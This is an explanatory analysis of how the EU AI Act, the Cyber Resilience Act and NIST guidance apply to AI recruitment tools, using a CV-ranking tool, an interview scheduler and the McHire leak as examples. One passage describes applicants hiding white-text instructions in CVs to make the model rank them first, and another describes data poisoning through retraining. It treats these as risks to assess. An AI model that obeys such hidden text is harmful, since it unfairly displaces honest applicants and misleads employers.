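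An assessor who had tested only the chatbot would have found it fairly secure. Paradox.ai's own penetration tests also missed the access flaw. The company had announced in February 2019 that it had passed two demanding security audits (Krebs on Security, 2025). Paradox.ai explained that it did not hold its contractors to its internal standards at the time. In June 2025, malware on a developer's computer also stole hundreds of mostly weak passwords, although the company said few of them still worked. None of these problems involved a model. *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, a training text on AI and data protection, warns organisations not to ignore threats just because they aren't specific to AI.

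### What the AI Act makes a provider assess

Suppose a software company sells European employers a tool that reads CVs and ranks the applicants. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, the company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. Annex III of the Act lists filtering job applications and evaluating candidates as high-risk uses, so the company has to assess the tool before selling it. Unlike the maker of the tumour tool, the company can certify its own compliance without a regulator's permission.

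The assessment starts from the intended purpose, which the Act defines by the provider's instructions, sales material (including salespeople's promises) and technical documentation. If the manual says that a recruiter must read every application but the website advertises "shortlists with no reading", the provider can't rely on the manual alone.

The provider also has to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. For example, some recruiters with 1,000 applications will read only the 50 that the tool ranks highest.

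Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. It must:

1. identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when employers use the tool as intended;
2. estimate and evaluate those risks, including under foreseeable misuse;
3. evaluate further risks that appear in data collected after the sale;
4. take measures against the risks and judge whether what remains is acceptable.

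The provider also has to test the tool against measures and thresholds that it chose beforehand. Springlex's *Article 15 Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity* reproduces the Act's definition of risk, which is the usual combination of probability and severity. Article 9 covers harm to people, so an unfairly rejected applicant counts even if the provider and the employer lose nothing. ETSI's standard, by contrast, lets operators judge controls against their own risk tolerance.

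Suppose 20 of the 1,000 applicants hide white text in their CVs telling the model to rank them first, and this works for half of them. Ten of the 50 interviews then go to people who cheated, and nine or ten honest applicants lose theirs. A recruiter who reads every CV may notice that some strong candidates were ranked around 60th. If the recruiter reads only the top 50, which is a foreseeable misuse, the attack success rate is still 50%, but the harm is much harder to discover because the recruiter never sees those candidates.

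Article 15, as DATUREX reproduces it, requires high-risk systems to withstand outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change how a system is used, what it produces or how well it performs. Where appropriate, the provider needs measures against data poisoning, poisoned pretrained components, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. Prompt injection isn't on the list by name, but the white text is covered because it is an input designed to make the model err.

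The McHire leak fits this wording less well, because someone who only reads a record doesn't alter the system's use, outputs or performance. Article 15 mentions attacks on confidentiality, but only in a sentence about weaknesses specific to AI. The Act's introductory recitals, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, are broader. Under them, providers should also take into account the underlying computer infrastructure, which attackers can exploit. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't themselves create duties. A provider would still be unwise to rely on the narrow reading, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already requires security appropriate to the risk whenever an organisation processes personal data.

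Article 15 also leaves open how much security is enough, since it requires an "appropriate" level without setting a maximum attack success rate. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis of the article, examines the difficulties of putting it into practice. An employer can still ask the provider what it tested. The tool's instructions must state its accuracy, as the European Commission's *Article 15* explains, and another part of the Act requires them to describe its level of cybersecurity.

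### What the Cyber Resilience Act adds

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, covers hardware and software on the European market that people can be expected to connect to a device or network. It includes processing on the manufacturer's servers if the product can't perform one of its functions without it. The Act excludes some products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and cars.

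The law therefore covers a ranking tool that employers install on their own computers and a phone app that depends on the vendor's servers. It probably doesn't cover a tool that employers use only through a website, because it treats that as a service. McHire's administration site seems to have worked this way. Two vendors with the same model and applicant data could thus have different duties because one supplies a program to install.

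Article 13 of this law requires the manufacturer to assess the product's cybersecurity risks and to use the results from planning through maintenance. The assessment must cover the product's intended purpose, its reasonably foreseeable use, the conditions of use, the assets to be protected and how long people will use the product. The manufacturer must update the assessment during the support period, which normally lasts at least five years, and must also check third-party components.

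"Reasonably foreseeable use" is broader than misuse, because it includes uses that the manual neither describes nor forbids. For example, an employer might keep rejected applications in the ranking tool in case another job comes up. If the employer receives 20,000 applications a year and keeps them for five years, a leak would expose 100,000 applications instead of 20,000. The manufacturer should allow for this, even though it isn't misuse.

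| Question | AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Cyber Resilience Act, Article 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Which products? | High-risk AI systems, however the provider delivers them | Connected hardware and software, with or without AI |
| Which uses? | Intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse | Intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable use |
| Which harms? | Harm to health, safety and fundamental rights | Security incidents and their effects |
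| A password of "123456" | Covered on a broad reading | Clearly covered |
| Unfair ranking with no attacker | Covered | Not covered |

The AI Act treats a high-risk AI system as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if the system falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets that law's conditions. This rule was originally only in the Cyber Resilience Act, and lawmakers added it to the AI Act in 2026 to make it more visible. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the new text. To use the rule, the manufacturer must show in its declaration of conformity that the product provides the protection Article 15 requires, and therefore still has to address data poisoning and hidden text in CVs.

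The rule doesn't work in reverse, and it doesn't cover accuracy or the rest of Article 9. A vendor with a secure tool would still have to check whether it ranks older applicants unfairly. A vendor whose tool exists only as a website probably can't use the rule and would have to show compliance with Article 15 directly.

### The new dates and the missing standard

These duties were due to apply to recruitment tools from 2 August 2026, but less than a month before that date, EU lawmakers adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed them. Annex III systems now have until 2 December 2027, and AI in products already covered by EU safety laws has until 2 August 2028. National Law Review confirms that AI used in employment falls under Annex III. The Cyber Resilience Act's main duties apply nine days after the Annex III deadline, on 11 December 2027, as set in 2024.

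A recruitment tool already on the market before 2 December 2027 is exempt from the AI Act's high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. The exemption depends on when the first copy went on the market, so a vendor that starts selling on 1 December can continue to sell identical copies for years, even though a competitor that starts two days later has to comply immediately. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

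The exemption gives a vendor a reason to postpone improvements, including security improvements that require a redesign. Few vendors will be able to postpone them for long. A vendor that rents its language model from another company may have to replace it within a year or two, and a new model could well count as a significant change.

Providers also lack most of the standards meant to show them how to comply. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that standard covers. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies to write these standards, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated on 21 October 2026, only the standard on quality management had appeared. Providers can use ETSI's EN 304 223 as a checklist in the meantime, but following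 it doesn't give them the same legal presumption.

### From sorting interview slots to rejecting candidates

Suppose the vendor also sells a scheduler, which compares applicants' free hours with interviewers' calendars and offers each applicant a time. The scheduler is used in recruitment, but the Act exempts systems that perform only a narrow procedural task and pose no significant risk. A system loses the exemption if it profiles people, for example by giving the earliest slots to applicants it rates as most reliable. To use the exemption, the vendor must document its assessment that the scheduler qualifies before selling it, and must register the scheduler in an EU database. The 2026 amendments shortened the registration form but kept the duty to document the assessment.

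An employer then adds a rule that rejects any applicant if the scheduler finds no free slot in the next two weeks. The model, the server and the data stay the same, but the scheduler now filters applicants. It will tend to reject people who have a second job or care for a relative.

An attack would also do more harm under the new use. Suppose 80 people apply each working day, and an intruder fills the calendars with fake bookings that nobody notices for three working days. The 240 affected applicants would have waited longer for an interview under the old use, but now they would all receive rejections, and most would have no reason to question them. An assessor who had rated the impact of this attack at 1 or 2 out of 5 would have to raise the rating.

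The legal consequences depend on who makes the change.

| Who makes the change | AI Act | Cyber Resilience Act, if it covers the scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor, in a new version | The vendor must meet all the high-risk duties before release | The vendor must update its risk assessment and show again that the product is secure |
| The employer, for its own use | The employer becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties | The employer doesn't become the manufacturer, because it doesn't supply the product to anyone else |
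| A consultancy that resells the changed scheduler | The consultancy becomes the provider | The consultancy becomes the manufacturer |

Many employers would not expect to be in the second row. Mills (2026) warns in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that organisations take on a provider's obligations when they repurpose someone else's system for a high-risk use. An employer that repurposed a scheduler in this way would have to assess a system it didn't build and may not be able to inspect.

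Under the 2026 amendments, the original vendor must give the employer sufficient technical documentation, describe known limitations and ways the system can fail, and provide access for testing. But the vendor has none of these duties if it clearly stated that nobody should turn the scheduler into a high-risk system. Such a statement in the manual could therefore leave the employer with duties it has no practical way of fulfilling, and its only safe choice would be to remove the rule.

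The Act also has a gap before the change. Article 9 applies only to high-risk systems, so it doesn't require the scheduler's vendor to consider that employers might use the scheduler to reject people, although that is probably its most harmful foreseeable misuse. The Cyber Resilience Act may require the vendor to consider only the security consequences of this use. A careful vendor would assess the misuse anyway, or make the scheduler refer applicants who don't get a slot to a recruiter.

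A substantial modification to a tool that is already high-risk requires a new conformity assessment, the formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. The Cyber Resilience Act has a similar test based on its own security requirements. The table applies these tests to the ranking tool, although a regulator might disagree about the borderline cases.

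| Change | New conformity assessment under the AI Act? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor adds a missing access check | Probably not | The fix reduces risk and leaves the purpose alone |
| The vendor retrains the model each month on recent hires | No, if the original assessment covered this and the results stay within its limits | The provider planned the change |
| The vendor replaces a simple scoring formula with a language model | Probably | Applicants can now try prompt injection |
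| An employer turns an advisory ranking into automatic rejection | Yes, if the original purpose was only to advise | The intended purpose has changed |

Even where the answer is no, the provider has to keep its risk management up to date. For example, the access check might block a recruiter who needs to see an application. The GDPR may also restrict the last change, because it gives people rights against significant decisions that are fully automated.

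The exemption for older tools depends on changes to the design, not the purpose. An employer that bought the scheduler in 2027 and added the rejection rule in 2028 might argue that the exemption still applies because it changed only a setting. That argument looks weak, because the exemption covers high-risk systems already on the market, and the scheduler wasn't high-risk when the vendor sold it.

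### The US federal approach

US federal agencies assess their systems under FIPS 199, a 2004 NIST standard that doesn't bind private companies such as McDonald's. The agency separately rates the harm that would follow from a loss of confidentiality, of integrity and of availability. Each rating is low for a limited adverse effect, moderate for a serious one, and high for a severe or catastrophic one. The highest of the three ratings determines the baseline, the agency's starting list of controls from NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53.

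Suppose a federal agency used the scheduler before and after the change. It might rate it like this:

| | Sorting interview slots | Rejecting candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Moderate: a leak exposes applicants' contact details | Moderate: the same |
| Integrity | Low: someone gets the wrong interview time | Moderate: qualified people lose the chance of a job |
| Availability | Low: staff can arrange interviews by phone | Low: staff can read the applications themselves |
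| Baseline | Moderate | Moderate |

The integrity rating rises, but the baseline stays the same because it depends on the highest of the three ratings. In the EU, the same change would take the scheduler from needing a brief written justification to having to meet nearly all the duties for high-risk systems. Using the highest rating prevents lower ratings from offsetting a serious weakness, but it can also hide a change of use. The agency should keep all three ratings and reconsider its controls whenever one of them changes.

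FIPS 199 ratings don't depend on how likely an attack is. For harm to individuals, the standard describes a high rating in terms of death or life-threatening injury. Thousands of unfair rejections might therefore be rated only moderate unless they also severely damaged the agency's work.

NIST is adapting its controls to AI through overlays, which adjust a baseline for particular circumstances. It plans to cover five uses: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. In a January outline, NIST (2026) used a recruitment tool as one of two examples of predictive AI. The tool scans CVs, predicts how well candidates will do and automates the first round of screening. The organisation then updates the model with the results of interviews and hires. This makes data poisoning possible, because if an applicant with hidden text in their CV is hired, that CV may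 become an example of success in the model's next update.

The outline links attacks from NIST's taxonomy to controls such as least privilege, input validation, output filtering and penetration testing. It assumes the organisation has already rated the system as moderate and put the moderate baseline in place.

McHire shows why an assessor should check that assumption first. The outline's proposed controls include access enforcement, which would cover the missing check on applicants' records. But rules about passwords and unused accounts are in the ordinary baseline, so a company that read only the overlay might never look for a test account from 2019. NIST has said it will revisit the assumption in light of comments.

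The overlays are late. NIST had planned to publish drafts of the overview and the predictive AI volume by the end of June 2026, and to finish the series in 2027. On 20 October, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed the January outline as the latest text. The main news since January was the project's new name, which follows the White House order on terminology.

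NIST is also writing a broader guide, the Cyber AI Profile, which applies its voluntary Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. It helps an organisation decide which results matter most, and the overlays are meant to supply the controls. Participants at a workshop in January 2026 asked about the profile's stability over time and called for consistent terminology and more examples of use. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2026) published these comments in August in *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* to inform the next draft.

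### Complaints about burden and overlap

The main complaint about the AI Act in Europe is overregulation. Raposo (2026) makes this complaint in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, arguing that the Act places excessive demands on high-risk systems. She calls the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that the EU has only gained time.

The lawmakers partly agree with Raposo. They acknowledge in the 2026 regulation that compliance has been a heavier burden than expected, but they attribute this to the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities rather than to the duties themselves. If they are right, the burden should fall once the standards appear, whereas Raposo's view implies that providers will face much the same problem in December 2027. The delay alone hasn't made Article 15 any clearer, but only one standard has been published so far, so it is too early to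 tell who is right.

Another problem is that the laws overlap. The vendor of an installable ranking tool may have to show that the tool is secure under the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act and the GDPR. The lawmakers reply that the AI Act deals with risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour, and complements other product laws without duplicating them. They add that companies can include the AI assessment in their existing risk management, and the rule linking the Cyber Resilience Act to Article 15 removes some repetition.

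This reply is reasonable about the technical work. A vendor needs only one map of the system and one list of threats, and a single access check on applicants' records would help it comply with all three laws. But it would still have to describe that check in documents for different authorities.

That cost is hardest on small vendors. If the paperwork costs €60,000, a vendor with 3,000 customers can recover it by charging each €20, but a vendor with 30 customers has to charge each €2,000. The amendments therefore let smaller companies use a simplified form for technical documentation and fit their quality management to their size. The required level of protection stays the same, as it should, because even a small vendor may hold millions of job applications if one customer is as large as McDonald's.
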